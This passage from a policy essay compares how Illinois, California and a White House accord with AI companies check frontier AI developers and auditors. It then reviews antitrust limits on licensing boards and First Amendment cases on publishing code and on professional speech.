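The state doesn't approve the auditors. In May, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being one, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The final text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models, but no official checks this before the audit starts.

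Another part of the Act requires large frontier developers to register, which is similar to licensing firms. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. Registration falls short of a licence because the Act sets no test of competence and gives officials no stated power to refuse a company.

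A company that fails to file may have to pay $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company it applies to. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

California regulates auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's two laws on auditors on 9 September. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Auditors that meet the criteria can receive an official designation, which they could lose for reasons such as lying in their application, a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

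Legislators dropped the early draft's presumption of reasonable care. A court may treat an audit as evidence, but not as conclusive. Companies therefore have much less reason to volunteer than they would under Ball's plan.

SB 813 also requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the state expertise it may lack, but gives the companies some influence over who may check them. Including competitors might help, since each can object to a rule that favours another, though they could still all agree that audits should be easy.

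AB 1405, the other California law, is closer to a licence. From 2029, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. Applicants pay a yearly fee and describe the standards they use, but take no test. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to respond, and a removed auditor can't lawfully do this work.

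An auditor may not assess its own work. It also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company within the past 12 months, had an important role in the matter under audit. Nobody working on the audit may seek a job with the company while the audit lasts. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

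The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's standards, they count as meeting the law's independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. A profession that already disciplines its own members could therefore oversee part of AI auditing.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered that and 50 auditors registered, they would pay an average of $100,000 to $200,000 each per year, which could keep small auditors out.

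Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are "just the first step" towards audit requirements. A state could both require audits and approve the auditors in advance.

This would avoid many of the difficulties of licensing engineers. The state would have far fewer people to assess, nobody would need to define an AI engineer, and beginners could still learn wherever someone would hire them. The main weakness is timing. In the imagined release with the out-of-date test, a yearly auditor might discover the mistake months after the launch. An auditor also could not stop an engineer who hid a bad result from moving to another company.

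### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 relies on the companies' own promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord names no common auditor or standard test. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

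The accord's arrangement is like INPO, but without visiting inspectors, grades or a regulator in the background. None of its reported terms includes a penalty, whereas a company that skips its audit in Illinois will face a fine. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does, though, quote the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology changes.

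Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October he also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

### When a licensing board can break antitrust law

North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists. When salons and shops began to offer cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent out at least 47 letters telling people to stop. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of illegally suppressing competition.

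Federal antitrust law generally exempts the states themselves. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that if active members of a trade control its board, the board is exempt only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must have no stake in the market, review the substance of the board's decisions, and have the power to veto or change them.

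Many boards are open to this kind of challenge. In 2017 the law professor Rebecca Allensworth published a survey of 1,790 state licensing boards, which found that 85 percent were required by law to fill most of their seats with active members of the profession.

Suppose a state set up an AI board and gave five of its nine seats to engineers from frontier companies. If the board refused a licence to a competitor of those companies, the competitor could sue under antitrust law unless a state official had properly reviewed the refusal. That official would need to understand the board's technical reasons, so the state would still need its own experts.

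Sharma's licensing body would be federal, and Congress could exempt it from antitrust law. A private peer body wouldn't have that protection unless Congress granted it. If the body's members agreed not to sell computing power to a company that had failed the body's inspection, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

### Free speech and the right to publish code

Courts may treat some of an AI engineer's work as speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written, because export law treated such software as a weapon. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech, as Mark and Scher describe.

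An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, but only about source code, which programmers can read. It didn't decide the status of object code, which computers run. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, so the opinion isn't binding. The government also relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

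The government has won cases too. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This seems reasonable, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. They also think the amendment probably protects text that people write with a model, so a developer could argue that restricting the model restricts its users' speech.

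Licensing engineers also raises the question of how far a state may control what professionals say. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, but it allowed states to regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech.

The Court returned to the question in March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. A licensed counsellor who treated clients only by talking with them had challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that tries to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held 8–1 that the ban restricted her speech based on its viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have applied a stricter test.

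After this ruling, a state can't use a professional licence to justify controlling what engineers say about AI. But the case was about what a licensed person may say, and didn't decide who needs a licence. Starting a training run on 10,000 chips is also much closer to conduct than talking to a patient is.

Engineering licensing rules can still be too broad. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights and called himself an engineer without holding a licence. In 2018 a federal court ruled that the state had violated his right to free speech.

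Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a system in which officials approve models before release, if developers get fair procedures. In earlier cases on licences for speech, the Supreme Court has required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Congress would also have to pass a law giving an agency the power to approve models, because courts are unlikely to find that power in an older, general statute.

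Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Congress could probably require a licence for very large training runs, but it would struggle to stop an unlicensed engineer from publishing a paper on training methods or teaching a class about them. Such a licence would therefore limit who could practise on large models much more than who could learn the theory.

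On rare occasions, courts have blocked the publication of technical knowledge. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.
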